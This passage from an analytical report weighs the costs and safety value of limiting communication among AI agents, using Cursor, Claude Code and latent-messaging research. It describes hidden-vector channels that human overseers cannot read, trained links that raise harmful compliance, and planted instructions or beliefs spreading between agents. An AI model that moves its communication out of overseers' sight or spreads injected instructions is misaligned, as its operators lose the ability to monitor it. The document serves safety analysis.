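Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45 per cent of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano solved 5 per cent of the tasks alone and 35 per cent in either a hub-only or an all-to-all team, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 75 per cent alone and 70 per cent in either team. If the pattern holds, better models will make communication less valuable on any given task, so firms will lose less by limiting it.

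The same research group has drawn rather different conclusions from its data. In the January 2026 post, Kim and colleagues wrote that smarter models "accelerate" the need for multi-agent systems, provided the arrangement suits the task. The journal version later that year, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), has a title that suggests the opposite. Its abstract describes the 45 per cent threshold as a practical rule for choosing an arrangement, not a universal principle.

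The threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 pairings of model and benchmark (94 per cent) on the two later benchmarks. But these benchmarks had only 20 tasks each, so one task changes a score by 5 percentage points, and a typical result has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Some of the correct predictions depend on a single task. GPT-5 nano, for example, solved 25 per cent of Terminal-Bench tasks when working alone and 30 per cent in its best team.

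The statistical support is also weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Kim and colleagues fitted a model that predicts success from the language model's ability, the task and the arrangement. Its cross-validated R-squared is 0.373, meaning it explains about 37 per cent of the variation in results it was not fitted to. The first version of the paper, which used four benchmarks, reported 0.513. The term that directly tests the threshold idea measures whether extra agents help less when one agent already does well. It is significant before a correction for having only six benchmarks (p = 0.004), but not after (p = 0.105). A simpler term remains significant after the correction, but it shows only that tasks on which one agent does well are also easier for teams.

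Stronger models have since replaced all nine in the main study. Kim and colleagues ran three newer ones on BrowseComp-Plus, with these success rates in per cent:

| Model | One agent | Isolated | Hub-only | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 35 | 48 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36 | 40 | 44 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34 | 36 | 48 | 40 |

Both Gemini models scored 14 points higher with their best team than alone, nearly five times the average gain of the older models. If the overheads stayed the same, the break-even value for Gemini 3 Pro would be 2.63 / 0.14 ≈ 19 units instead of 91. For GPT-5.2, which did better than Gemini 3 Pro when working alone, it would be about 88. A firm might therefore abandon a ban on messages between agents when using one company's model but keep it when using another's for the same task.

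Other studies that control computation more tightly mostly favour single agents over teams. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning (2026)* gave one agent and five kinds of team equal budgets of thinking tokens for questions that require several linked facts. With Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini models, the single agent matched or beat the teams unless its ability to use its context had deteriorated beyond a certain point. In the nine studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than single-agent methods that took several samples or had a matched budget.

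Long software projects are the main counterexample. In *Agensh (2026)*, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had six hours for each of five demanding tasks. The average test pass rate was 19.3 per cent with one agent, 20.7 per cent with 8, 26.5 per cent with 32 and 28.8 per cent with 128. On the one task tried with even more agents, a program called pandoc, the pass rate rose from 33.9 per cent with one agent to 55.1 per cent with 1,024. Because the limit was on time, the larger groups could use far more computation. The experiment also varied the number of agents but not the links between them, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from communication.

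These results are compatible with the 45 per cent threshold, because even a much stronger model working alone scored far below it on such difficult tasks. A better model may make teams unnecessary for today's work, but the firm may then start giving it harder work on which teams help. A communication limit would then cost the firm less on each existing task, but not necessarily less overall. More capable agents may also not make full use of their communication channels. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) found that agents can fail to cooperate even when they lose nothing by helping.

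Larger teams also spend more of their effort on coordination. Kim and colleagues fitted the curve T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724 to their results, where T is the number of turns and n the number of agents. It predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, though it extrapolates from small teams. *Avalon-M1 (2026)*, a study of agents trained on rewards for the whole group, similarly found that code output grew more slowly than group size, while public communication grew faster.

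The groups in *Avalon-M1* settled into a pattern in which private messages ran between a hub and the other agents, while agents widely followed public messages. If other groups organise themselves similarly, a firm would lose little by banning private messages between workers. It would probably lose much more by closing the public channel, where a malicious instruction could reach many agents at once.

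## Two coding products: Cursor and Claude Code

Agents in commercial coding products may work on the same code for hours or weeks, far longer than in most of the benchmarks. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, tried several arrangements and settled on workers that don't message each other. Anthropic began with a similar arrangement but has since given the agents in Claude Code, its coding product, several ways to message one another. Neither company gave safety as its reason for keeping workers apart.

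### How Cursor separated its workers

Wilson Lin described how Cursor ran hundreds of agents on a single project in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* in January 2026, and gave more detail a month later in *Towards self-driving codebases*. The main test project was a web browser. At first, one agent divided the work into pieces and people manually started other agents on them. These agents got through more work than one agent, but the results were not much better. Lin noted that the agents couldn't communicate with each other or give feedback on the project as a whole.

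Cursor then gave the agents equal status and a shared file. Each agent looked up what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. Before writing to the file, an agent had to lock it, which kept the others out until it released the lock. Agents held locks for too long, failed to release them or wrote to the file without locking it. Twenty agents did only as much work as two or three would have (one to three in Lin's later account). The group therefore lost at least 85 per cent of its capacity, mostly to waiting.

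Cursor also tried a version without locks, in which a change failed if another agent had altered the file in the meantime. This reduced the overhead, but agents still preferred small, safe changes and none took on the hard parts of the project. Lin attributes this to the lack of a hierarchy.

The next versions separated planning from coding. In the final design:

1. A planner studies the project and writes tasks, but does no coding. It can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide that part again.
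2. A worker takes one task and works on its own copy of the code. It doesn't communicate with other workers or planners while it works.
3. When the worker finishes, it writes a single handoff note with its changes, findings and concerns. The software delivers the note to the planner that requested the task.
4. The planner revises its plan and writes further tasks.

Hundreds of workers wrote code for the browser at the same time for about a week, producing over a million lines. At the peak, they saved about 1,000 sets of changes an hour. Lin's reasons for the design all concern performance. He writes that information reaches the planners without the overhead of "cross-talk". Under the decision rule, Cursor would keep this limit even if it expected no savings from fewer accidents.

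Cursor did not run a controlled comparison, however. It changed the agents' roles along with their communication, and it switched from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and later GPT-5.2. Lin doesn't report a test in which workers messaged each other directly. Agents in the failed version coordinated through a shared file, and much of the delay came from locking it. His account is therefore good evidence against having equal agents share a task file, but weak evidence against peer messaging.

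The output figures are also hard to interpret. Lin wrote that Cursor did not intend the browser for outside use and expected its code to have imperfections. In *Claude Code Swarms*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) warned that commits per hour and lines of code can look impressive even when the work has little value.

### What Cursor's workers still shared

The workers could still influence each other through the code. In the January account, hundreds of them pushed changes to the same branch, the shared version of the project. A malicious instruction in a code comment could reach many workers without any of them sending a message.

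Cursor's design depended on this shared code. When Cursor required every set of changes to be error-free, a single typo could stop progress because many agents tried to fix it at once and got in each other's way. Cursor then let workers save code with small errors and relied on other agents to find and repair them. A safety team that wanted full isolation would have to remove this method of repair, which would probably be a far greater loss than a ban on messages.

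Cursor also removed an "integrator" agent that was supposed to control quality and resolve conflicts before workers' changes entered the project. Hundreds of workers had to wait for this one agent, and Cursor concluded that they could handle conflicts themselves. Both the restriction Cursor kept and the removal of this check made its agents faster. A safety team might have wanted to keep the integrator, since a central reviewer can catch harmful code as well as merge conflicts.

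Cursor did keep one practice that is useful for safety. It logged every agent message, action and command output with a timestamp, because its engineers needed the logs to find out why agents failed. Cursor also turned the research into a product. According to its *Expanding our long-running agents research preview*, customers on three of its paid plans could use long-running agents with a custom harness, the software that runs and directs the agents.

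### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's first well-documented multi-agent system was for research, not coding. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans how to answer a user's question and typically starts three to five subagents. The subagents search in parallel and report back to the lead, which decides whether it needs more research. While they work, they cannot coordinate with each other and the lead cannot redirect them. Anthropic chose this arrangement because it simplified coordination.

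On an internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents scored 90.2 per cent higher than Opus 4 alone. This is a relative gain, and Anthropic did not publish the underlying scores. Kim and colleagues' hub-only teams had a similar relative gain of 81 per cent on Finance Agent.

The team also used many more tokens. In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so the team uses about 3.75 times as many as one agent. Suppose one agent solves 40 per cent of tasks and the team solves 76 per cent, which is 90 per cent more. If one agent's attempt costs 1 unit, the team breaks even when

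v = (3.75 − 1) / (0.76 − 0.40) ≈ 7.6 units.

At 50 cents per attempt, a solved task would have to be worth at least $3.80. The true figure may be lower because the subagents ran on a cheaper model.

Some of the gain probably came from the extra tokens rather than from how the team was organised. On the web-browsing test BrowseComp, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. It did not report how a single agent would perform with 3.75 times its usual tokens.

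In the same post, Anthropic called the lack of coordination between subagents a bottleneck. It expected that letting agents work without waiting for each other would become worth the added complexity as models improved. But it reported that early agents had distracted each other with too many updates, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. It considered most coding tasks less suitable for teams of agents than research tasks. Less than eight months later, it released a feature in a coding product that let agents message each other directly.

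### How messaging spread through Claude Code

Claude Code already had subagents, which worked on a task and returned the result. On 5 February 2026, version 2.1.32 added agent teams, in which a lead agent starts several "teammates" that share a task list and can message each other directly. Anthropic's *Changelog* called the feature a "token-intensive" research preview, and users had to switch it on. Osmani wrote the same day that subagents, unlike teammates, could not talk to each other.

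That difference has since narrowed. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, in the version of 24 October 2026, states that subagents can message each other if Claude named them when it started them. Anthropic's software also gives each subagent that has the messaging tool a list of the other named agents it can contact. The change probably came within two months of the launch of teams, because on 2 April *Claude Code Digest* (2026), an automated summary of the documentation, mentioned subagents communicating by ID.

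Version 2.1.224 then let a user's sessions message each other, according to Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026). A session is one running instance of Claude Code, and a developer may have several open for different parts of a project. Claude can message another session without being asked, for example to report a change that affects that session's work. The next version extended this to sessions on other machines, according to Ishikawa's *Claude Code v2.1.225~v2.1.226 Major Updates* (2026).

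| Date in 2026 | Who can message whom | Default |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Teammates in an agent team | Off |
| Probably by 2 April | Named subagents in one session | No switch needed |
| 3–7 August | A user's separate sessions on one machine | On |
| 7–8 August | A user's sessions on different machines | On if both sessions use Remote Control |

The Remote Control service links sessions to a user's other devices. By 22 September, Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* stated that messaging between separate sessions was on by default, with "nothing to enable". Customers who use Claude through another company's cloud, such as Amazon Bedrock, got messaging between sessions on the same machine somewhat later, with version 2.1.248.

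A customer can therefore lose a limit without deciding to drop it. If a firm chose subagents in February because they couldn't communicate with each other, a software update could have given them a channel by October. To keep the limit, the firm would have to notice the change and switch the channel off.

Teams were still experimental and off by default on 24 October. Once a user switches them on, a named subagent normally starts as a teammate. Claude sometimes names a subagent so that it can message the subagent later, and can therefore form a team that nobody asked for.

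Some limits remained. A teammate cannot start its own team, and in March Anthropic fixed a bug that had let teammates do so by accident. Osmani called this limit deliberate, and his reasons included runaway token costs and the loss of human oversight. Anthropic's documentation lists it only as one of the feature's limitations.

### The controls Anthropic offers

A customer who wants to stop a single teammate from sending messages has few ways to do so. Anthropic lets users define reusable agents and list tools that these agents may not use. But when such an agent runs as a teammate in the default display mode, Claude Code gives it the messaging tool even if its definition disallows it. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but the reason is probably that teammates need messages to coordinate.

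A general permission rule can remove the messaging tool, but this affects subagents and teammates as well as separate sessions. An administrator can combine this rule with a setting that refuses incoming messages to switch off messaging between agents for the whole organisation. Banning all messages is much easier than banning selected links, so a firm that wants to cut only one dangerous link may have to give up useful ones too.

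Most of Anthropic's own precautions leave the channel open and restrict what a message can do:

- **No borrowed authority:** Claude Code tells the receiving agent that a message came from another session, not from the user. The message cannot approve a permission request.
- **Screening:** in "auto mode", where an automated classifier takes over many permission decisions, the classifier also reviews messages between agents before delivery. Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August.
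- **Holding:** if only one of two separate sessions skips permission prompts, Claude Code by default holds messages between them until the user approves.
- **Throttling:** the receiving session limits repeated messages from one sender and drops identical ones, so a loop between two sessions stops by itself.

These precautions address unauthorised actions and runaway exchanges, so they are closer to safety measures than anything in Cursor's account. They also reduce capability only slightly, because ordinary messages still arrive. They vary in strength. Software prevents a message from approving a permission request, but the rule against changing configuration at another session's request is only an instruction to the model. Screening works only if the classifier detects the harmful message.

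Anthropic seems to have relaxed one check between agents. In February, Osmani described how a lead agent could review a teammate's plan for risky work and reject it before the teammate changed anything. According to the October documentation, Claude Code now approves such a plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. Permission prompts for edits and commands still apply.

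Meanwhile, Anthropic has tightened the separation between agents' files. By April, a subagent could work in its own worktree, a separate working copy of the project. The barrier around worktrees already covered file edits, and the August release extended it to shell commands that reach the main copy. Like Cursor's separate copies, worktrees prevent agents from overwriting each other's work, so developers have a practical reason to keep them. But in February Anthropic made Claude's automatically saved memory available across all worktrees of a project, which gives agents with separate files another way to share information.

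### Whether cost or demand explains the defaults

These defaults may exist because peer messaging is too expensive to leave on. Anthropic warns that teams use significantly more tokens than a single session, recommends starting with three to five teammates and advises a single session for routine work. But cost may not be the only reason teams stayed off for more than eight months. Anthropic may also be waiting until the feature works reliably. The October documentation lists several faults, such as teammates that don't come back when a user resumes a session and tasks that agents fail to mark as completed.

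The cost explanation also doesn't fit the channels that are on. Two sessions that a developer has already opened can exchange messages without starting another agent. The receiving session still uses tokens to read and act on each message, but a team needs a separate Claude instance for every teammate. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that removing agents saved far more tokens than removing links. The switch for teams therefore mainly controls how many agents run, and its default is poor evidence that customers would want to restrict messages.

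The other explanation is that vendors add messaging as soon as some customers gain from it. Every dated change in the table widened the set of agents that could message each other. OpenClaw, a rival agent product, also has cross-agent access on by default, according to its *Configuration*. But these releases show only what vendors offer, and customers may not use it. Anthropic also earns more when customers who pay by the token use more tokens, so its interests can differ from those of the firm that runs the agents.

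Vendors do not favour peer messaging for every kind of work either. For jobs too large for a handful of subagents, Anthropic recommends "dynamic workflows", in which Claude writes a script that runs many subagents in the background. As in Cursor's system, many agents can work without discussing the task with each other.

Overall, cost appears to limit the number of agents more than the messages between them. Vendors add messaging where it is cheap and useful, and keep workers apart where communication slows them down. Several kinds of evidence could test this reading:

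- **Usage shares by type of payment.** If cost holds teams back, customers who pay for each token should use them less than subscribers with unused allowance, provided their tasks are similar. Use should also rise when token prices fall.
- **The timing of a changed default.** If Anthropic switches teams on after fixing their faults, while token use stays the same, reliability was probably the main obstacle. A change that follows a large fall in cost would point to cost.
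- **Teams of equal size with and without peer messaging.** Such a comparison would separate the cost of messages from the cost of extra agents. Neither Lin's posts nor Anthropic's documentation includes one.
- **The share of organisations that switch messaging off.** This would show how often customers reject a channel that their vendor offers. Their reasons would matter too, since an administrator may want to save tokens or avoid distraction rather than prevent accidents.

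## Agents that exchange hidden vectors instead of text

Firms can also save on communication by having agents exchange hidden vectors instead of text. In experiments, agent teams that do this have run several times faster than teams that write text. But people cannot read the vectors, so a safety team would probably want to forbid them.

### How hidden-vector messages work

A language model converts the text it reads into long lists of numbers called hidden states. To write, it turns its latest hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks a token. The receiving agent then converts that text into its own hidden states. Agents that exchange hidden vectors skip both conversions by sending hidden states instead of text.

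Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a system called LatentMAS that does this in five steps:

1. The first agent reads the question and its instructions.
2. Instead of picking a token, it feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, after a matrix multiplication that makes the numbers resemble normal input. It repeats this up to 80 times, in place of written reasoning.
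3. The software copies the agent's key-value cache, the numbers that a model stores about everything it has processed so far, and puts them in front of the next agent's own.
4. The next agent continues as if it had done the first agent's reading and thinking itself.
5. Only the last agent writes text.

LatentMAS needs no training, but all its agents must have the same internal shape. Different models need a translator between them. *Recursive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a small trained network, called a link, to convert one model's hidden states into inputs that another model can use. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the translation directly, without training.

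In theory, a hidden state can hold far more than a token. Zou and colleagues assume that each of its d dimensions marks a feature as absent, positive or negative. One state then has 3^d possible values, and matching it in text takes at least d × log 3 / log V tokens, where V is the size of the vocabulary. For Qwen3-8B, an open model with d = 4,096, that is 377 tokens. The calculation estimates how much a state could hold under this assumption and doesn't measure how much a receiver uses.

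### The gains over text

Zou and colleagues tested LatentMAS on nine benchmarks of mathematics, science, common sense and code, with Qwen3 and Llama 3 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They arranged the agents either as a chain of planner, critic, refiner and solver, or as specialists in code, mathematics and science that reported to a summariser.

The paper's headline gain of 14.6 per cent in accuracy is relative to a single agent. Compared with text-based teams, LatentMAS ran 4 times as fast with 70.8 per cent fewer output tokens in the chain, and 4.3 times as fast with 83.7 per cent fewer in the team of specialists. Running time is a better guide to cost than output tokens, because the token count leaves out the hidden steps.

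Zou and colleagues report an accuracy gain over text teams of 2.8 per cent for the chain and 4.6 per cent for the specialists. Their results for individual benchmarks suggest smaller gains, averaging about 1.5 percentage points for the chain and 0.8 for the specialists over the 24 pairings of Qwen model and benchmark. Even in relative terms, the specialists' gain is only about 1.3 per cent.

A further test with Qwen3-8B separated hidden reasoning from hidden messages. The first two rows below come from the main results for the chain.

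| Reasoning | Messages | GSM8K (%) | MBPP+ (%) | MedQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 92.3 | 69.5 | 75.0 |
| Hidden | Hidden | 93.8 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Text | Hidden | 90.1 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Hidden | Text, last 128 tokens only | 85.5 | 66.4 | 65.9 |

Agents that still reasoned in text did worse with hidden messages than with written ones, so the accuracy gain depended on making the reasoning unreadable too. A firm could let its agents think in hidden states and write only short messages, but that was the least accurate of the four arrangements. The 128-token cap may explain much of the loss. Longer messages might recover some of it but would use more tokens.

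### Whether receivers use the messages

A team's higher accuracy doesn't prove that its agents learn anything from each other. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested whether they do by giving the receiver a hidden message that the sender had produced for a different question. On standard benchmarks that the receiver could solve alone, the swap changed the accuracy of LatentMAS with Qwen3 models by less than 2.8 percentage points.

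The result was very different when only the sender knew the necessary facts. With the right message, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a message about irrelevant facts, it got 23 to 25 per cent right, about the same as guessing among four options. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) also split the facts between two agents, using models that revise a whole draft instead of writing token by token. Accuracy was 80.8 per cent with the right message and 46.8 per cent with one from another question.

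Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, found both effects. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, hidden messages raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B by 15 points, and 8.3 of those points remained when the message came from another question. A firm might be able to get those 8.3 points another way, since they don't depend on the information in the message.

The tests with private facts matter more for safety because they show that hidden messages can carry facts reliably and that a receiver also acts on wrong ones. When Cheng and colleagues swapped messages in these tests, about 64 per cent of the receiver's answers followed the misleading message, and nobody could have spotted the mistake by reading it.

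### More compliance with harmful requests

In *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026) compared text messages with hidden vectors in three teams of small open models (1 to 8 billion parameters). The first team was a pair, the second was a chain of three, and the third, called the "mixture", had two experts who reported to a summariser. Each team used the same models and roles whether it communicated through text or through links that passed hidden vectors. The links were trained only on 1,904 mathematics problems, and the models themselves stayed unchanged.

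The researchers then sent each team 1,133 harmful requests from four safety benchmarks. They scored how far each team complied from 0 to 100, where higher is worse, and averaged the four benchmark scores.

| Team | Messages | Harmful compliance | MATH500 (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) | Tokens | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | Text | 4.4 | 51.5 | 33.7 | 729 | 2.65 |
| Pair | Hidden | 31.1 | 65.3 | 35.7 | 511 | 1.96 |
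| Chain | Text | 3.2 | 58.3 | 26.6 | 1,042 | 2.30 |
| Chain | Hidden | 31.7 | 59.5 | 30.2 | 501 | 1.84 |
| Mixture | Text | 12.5 | 80.6 | 34.7 | 1,123 | 8.44 |
| Mixture | Hidden | 20.8 | 76.8 | 43.2 | 532 | 3.34 |

A firm that looked only at accuracy and speed would usually choose hidden messages. All three teams ran faster with them, and accuracy was higher in five of six comparisons. But every team also complied with harmful requests more often, with increases in 11 of the 12 combinations of team and safety benchmark.

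In the pair, the probability that the receiving model would begin its answer with a refusal fell from 0.84 with text to 0.29 with the link. When the researchers forced the answer to start with "Sorry", harmful compliance fell from 31.1 to 1.6, so the model could still refuse but seldom started to. One explanation they offer is that the training rewarded correct answers but did not reward preserving refusals.

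The text teams had no trained part, so the rise may come from training the links rather than from using hidden vectors. The experiment didn't cover LatentMAS or StateBridge, which have no trained link.

Huzaifa and colleagues also tried to repair links they had deliberately compromised. They trained only the links, rewarding refusals of harmful requests and solutions to ordinary problems. Across nine cases, average harmful compliance fell from 70.3 to 4.8, slightly below the text teams' average of 6.7. Accuracy on MATH500 was almost the same as before the attacks (67.4 against 67.2 per cent), while GPQA-Diamond stayed lower (33.6 against 36.4). They did not report repairing links that had received only ordinary training, but the same method would probably work on those.

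A firm could test for this problem and perhaps fix it, because the harmful answer appears as text at the end. But the messages between agents would remain unreadable, so a safety team still couldn't see agents passing on malicious instructions or coordinating against the firm.

### The price of requiring readable text

Where the gains above hold, requiring agents to communicate in readable text has a positive alignment tax. Suppose a team that exchanges text costs $1.00 per task. A team that exchanges hidden vectors runs four times as fast, so it costs $0.25 per task, and it solves 1.5 percentage points more tasks, each worth $10. The readable-text rule then costs the firm $0.75 per task in extra running costs and $0.15 in lost task value. The firm keeps the rule only if the rule prevents expected losses (R) of at least $0.90 per task.

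Harmful compliance alone would seldom bring R to $0.90. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the pair's 26.7-point increase means about 27 more harmful answers per million requests, and each would have to cost the firm around $34,000 to reach that figure. Much of the damage would probably be external harm, which R leaves out.

The rule costs the firm less as computing prices fall, and only $0.34 per task if computing costs a quarter as much. But at any given price, a firm trying to cut costs has reason to use unreadable messages as well as fewer messages. The incentive to use unreadable messages may be stronger, since Li and colleagues saved few tokens by removing links alone.

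Agents can get some of the saving while still writing readable text. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of the field, describes RelayCaching, in which the sender writes its message as usual but the receiver reuses the numbers that the sender stored while writing, so it can skip most of the reading. The receiver produced its first token up to 4.7 times sooner with this method. The sender still has to write every token, and the stored numbers may reflect other things the sender has read, so the receiver may get information that isn't in the visible text.

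Liu also recommends hybrid messages for settings where people need to check what agents exchange. Each message pairs a short readable statement with a hidden part that carries the detail. A rule that only required every message to include readable text would allow this. To work as a safety limit, the rule would have to forbid any channel other than the readable text or require proof that the two parts match.

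Such proof is still at an early stage. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) describes an automated check that compares hidden messages with public statements about them. In tests using invented facts and one small model, the check caught 83.9 per cent of substituted messages and wrongly flagged 0.93 per cent of genuine ones. At those rates, a firm whose agents send 100,000 messages daily would get about 930 false alarms a day. If ten of those messages were substituted, the check would catch about eight.

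### What slows adoption

A firm needs access to a model's internals to read out hidden states and feed them into another agent. Open models such as Qwen and Llama allow this. A customer who can only exchange text with a closed model cannot set up an exchange of hidden states, however much it would save, so the vendor would have to do it.

Exchanging hidden vectors is harder when agents run on different models. A key-value cache from one model usually doesn't fit another, and translating it can fail. Cheng and colleagues found no sign that question-specific information got through the released version of one trained translator, C2C. If every pair of models needs separate translators, five models that all message each other need 20, one for each direction, and a firm may have to retrain some whenever it replaces a model.

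The messages are large as well. According to Liu, sending one saves time only if

t_saved > t_setup + S/B + t_align + t_inject,

where t_saved is the time that writing and reading text would have taken, S is the size of the message, B is the speed of the connection, and the other terms are the times for setting up the transfer, translating the message and inserting it. Suppose a cache of 300 megabytes saves two seconds. Over a connection that carries 30 gigabytes per second, the transfer takes a hundredth of a second. At 100 megabytes per second it takes three seconds, and text is faster even if the other steps take no time. Hidden messages therefore suit agents on the same machine or in the same data centre better than agents at different companies.

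Engineers also need to find out why a team of agents failed, as Cursor did with its logs. LatentMAS has a debug mode in which each agent writes a text answer alongside its hidden reasoning. Zou and colleagues checked this text on 100 problems. It was correct for 77 of the 80 problems that the team solved and contained errors for 18 of the 20 that it got wrong. But the agent writes the text separately, so it isn't a translation of the hidden message, and writing it uses tokens that the system was meant to save. A firm might switch on debug mode only after something has gone wrong.

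It is unclear whether any firm used hidden-vector messages in a commercial product in 2026. Liu's survey, which covers work up to 15 July, treats real-world deployment as an open problem, and the gains reported here come from research experiments, mostly with small models and short tasks. The most likely early users are companies that run many copies of one model on their own hardware, because they can access its hidden vectors and don't have to make different models work together. They include the large AI developers, which could switch to hidden messages inside a product without changing the text that customers see.

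## An experiment on how much safety withheld messages buy

The experiments so far mostly measured what a limit costs or saves. They do little to help a firm estimate R, the fall in its own expected losses from accidents, and a firm that has to guess R will give up a costly limit more readily. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) measured part of R by withholding messages from an agent and counting how often it then broke a rule.

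### Changing the message and nothing else

Comparing a single agent with a team doesn't isolate the effect of messages on safety, because a team also splits the work into roles, divides the information among several agents and may give them different tools. In Zhu's data, a single agent broke a rule in 0.7 per cent of risky cases and a communicating team of four in 21.4 per cent, but any of these differences could explain the gap. Matching the single agent and the team on token use doesn't solve the problem, because messages themselves change how many tokens the agents use.

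Zhu therefore kept the team fixed and varied only what reached the last agent:

1. The other agents work on a task and write a message to the executor, the only agent that can act. Zhu saves this work and reuses it in every condition.
2. The executor receives the real message, no message, or a neutral message in the same format.
3. It makes a single choice. It can check that the required condition is met and then do the task, do the task directly, or do nothing.
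4. A program carries out the choice in two versions of the task that differ in one fact. In a payment task, for example, the required approval might exist in the benign version and be missing in the risky one.

Acting directly completes the task in the benign version but breaks the rule in the risky one. Zhu counted completed tasks as well as violations, because an executor that does nothing never breaks a rule. A program scored the results without using a language model as a judge.

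The tasks imitated office work such as managing accounts, payments and documents. Zhu ran each task five times with each of four models: Claude Sonnet 5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 Next and Nemotron 3 Super. All agents in a team used the same model.

### Messages raised violations in some tasks and prevented them in others

In 48 "optional" tasks, the executor could act safely without help, because checking first was already on its list of choices. This gave 960 comparisons for each team size, with these results in per cent:

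| Team | Outcome | Real message | Neutral message | No message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | Violations, risky version | 31.7 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Two agents | Tasks completed, benign version | 97.1 | 66.7 | 56.9 |
| Four agents | Violations, risky version | 21.4 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Four agents | Tasks completed, benign version | 96.5 | 65.9 | 55.9 |

Withholding the message prevented nearly all violations, but largely because the executor often did nothing. In the team of four, the executor left 44 per cent of tasks undone even when nothing prevented it from completing them.

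In 12 "required-route" tasks, only the message told the executor how to look up the condition it had to check. With the message, it completed 88.7 per cent of the risky versions safely and broke no rules. Without it, safe completions fell to 14.6 per cent and violations rose to 10.0 per cent. A ban on messages would have made these agents less useful and more dangerous. But Zhu built the tasks to depend on the message, so the results show that such harm is possible but don't measure how common it is.

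### The advice in the message made the difference

Zhu then ran a follow-up on 959 of the saved messages from optional tasks. Violations fell from 22.7 per cent to 4.2 per cent when Zhu masked the message, and to 1.7 per cent when the executor received it only after making its choice. The second result is expected, since a message that late cannot affect the choice. Changing only the sender's name made almost no difference.

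Nearly all the risk came from the coordinating agent's advice to act directly. It gave this advice in 219 cases, and the executor broke a rule in 218 of them, compared with 21 when the messages were neutral. In the 713 cases where the coordinator recommended checking first, the executor never broke a rule, whereas with neutral messages it broke one in 39 of the same cases.

This also explains much of the difference between models. Claude Sonnet 5 never recommended acting directly, while the other three did so in 25 to 34 per cent of cases. Replacing Sonnet 5's messages with neutral ones prevented no violations and lowered completion by 41.3 percentage points. For Qwen3 Next, the same replacement lowered violations by 31.7 points and completion by 21.3. A firm could therefore lose its safety reason for a limit by switching models.

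The direction of the main effects is much more credible than their exact size. The tasks were synthetic and allowed only one action each. An agent in real work could look at the result of a first step, ask a question or change its plan, and Zhu did not test whether that would make messages more or less dangerous. Nobody independently checked that the tasks and rules were realistic. Zhu also designed the follow-up after seeing earlier results, and the executor changed its choice in 7.3 per cent of cases when Zhu repeated identical prompts.

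### When someone plants the harmful message

Zhu's coordinators gave bad advice by mistake, but an attacker could plant harmful instructions. In the studies that Jing and colleagues review, such instructions travelled through debates, direct messages and shared memory, where they can stay long after the exchange. The survey lists isolation between agents among the areas that researchers have studied less systematically.

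*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could convert other agents to a belief that they would then spread further. Six agents shared a coding project, and one of them began with the belief and could only send direct messages. The beliefs ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over people. An agent counted as converted if it clearly advocated the belief in its own memory file at the end.

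Harmful beliefs spread less well than benign ones. The belief in AI supremacy took hold among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Few agents converted when the first agent could reach only one other, so limiting links contained the spread in this test. But the researchers had refined the messages for teams in which the first agent could reach everyone, and an attacker could refine them for the narrower layout. A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune without removing any links. The researchers call the risk "real but currently limited".

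In *Share-Borne AI Virus (2026)*, harmful instructions spread through shared files only when agents encountered each other, so the number of affected agents grew roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps. Fewer encounters should therefore slow the spread.

However, a sparse network can be easier to take over than a fully connected one. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents that had settled on one of two words, using choices recorded from four older models. They then added agents that always used the other word and measured how many it took to switch the group to that word. In the network with the most uneven connections, the share needed was typically 3 per cent if these agents held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent if they were placed at random and 35 per cent if they held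 the least connected positions. For most models, a network was easier to switch than a population in which any agent could meet any other. Choosing between two words is far simpler than obeying a harmful instruction, but the result suggests that a firm should protect its coordinators before it worries about the total number of links.

### Why safe agents can form an unsafe team

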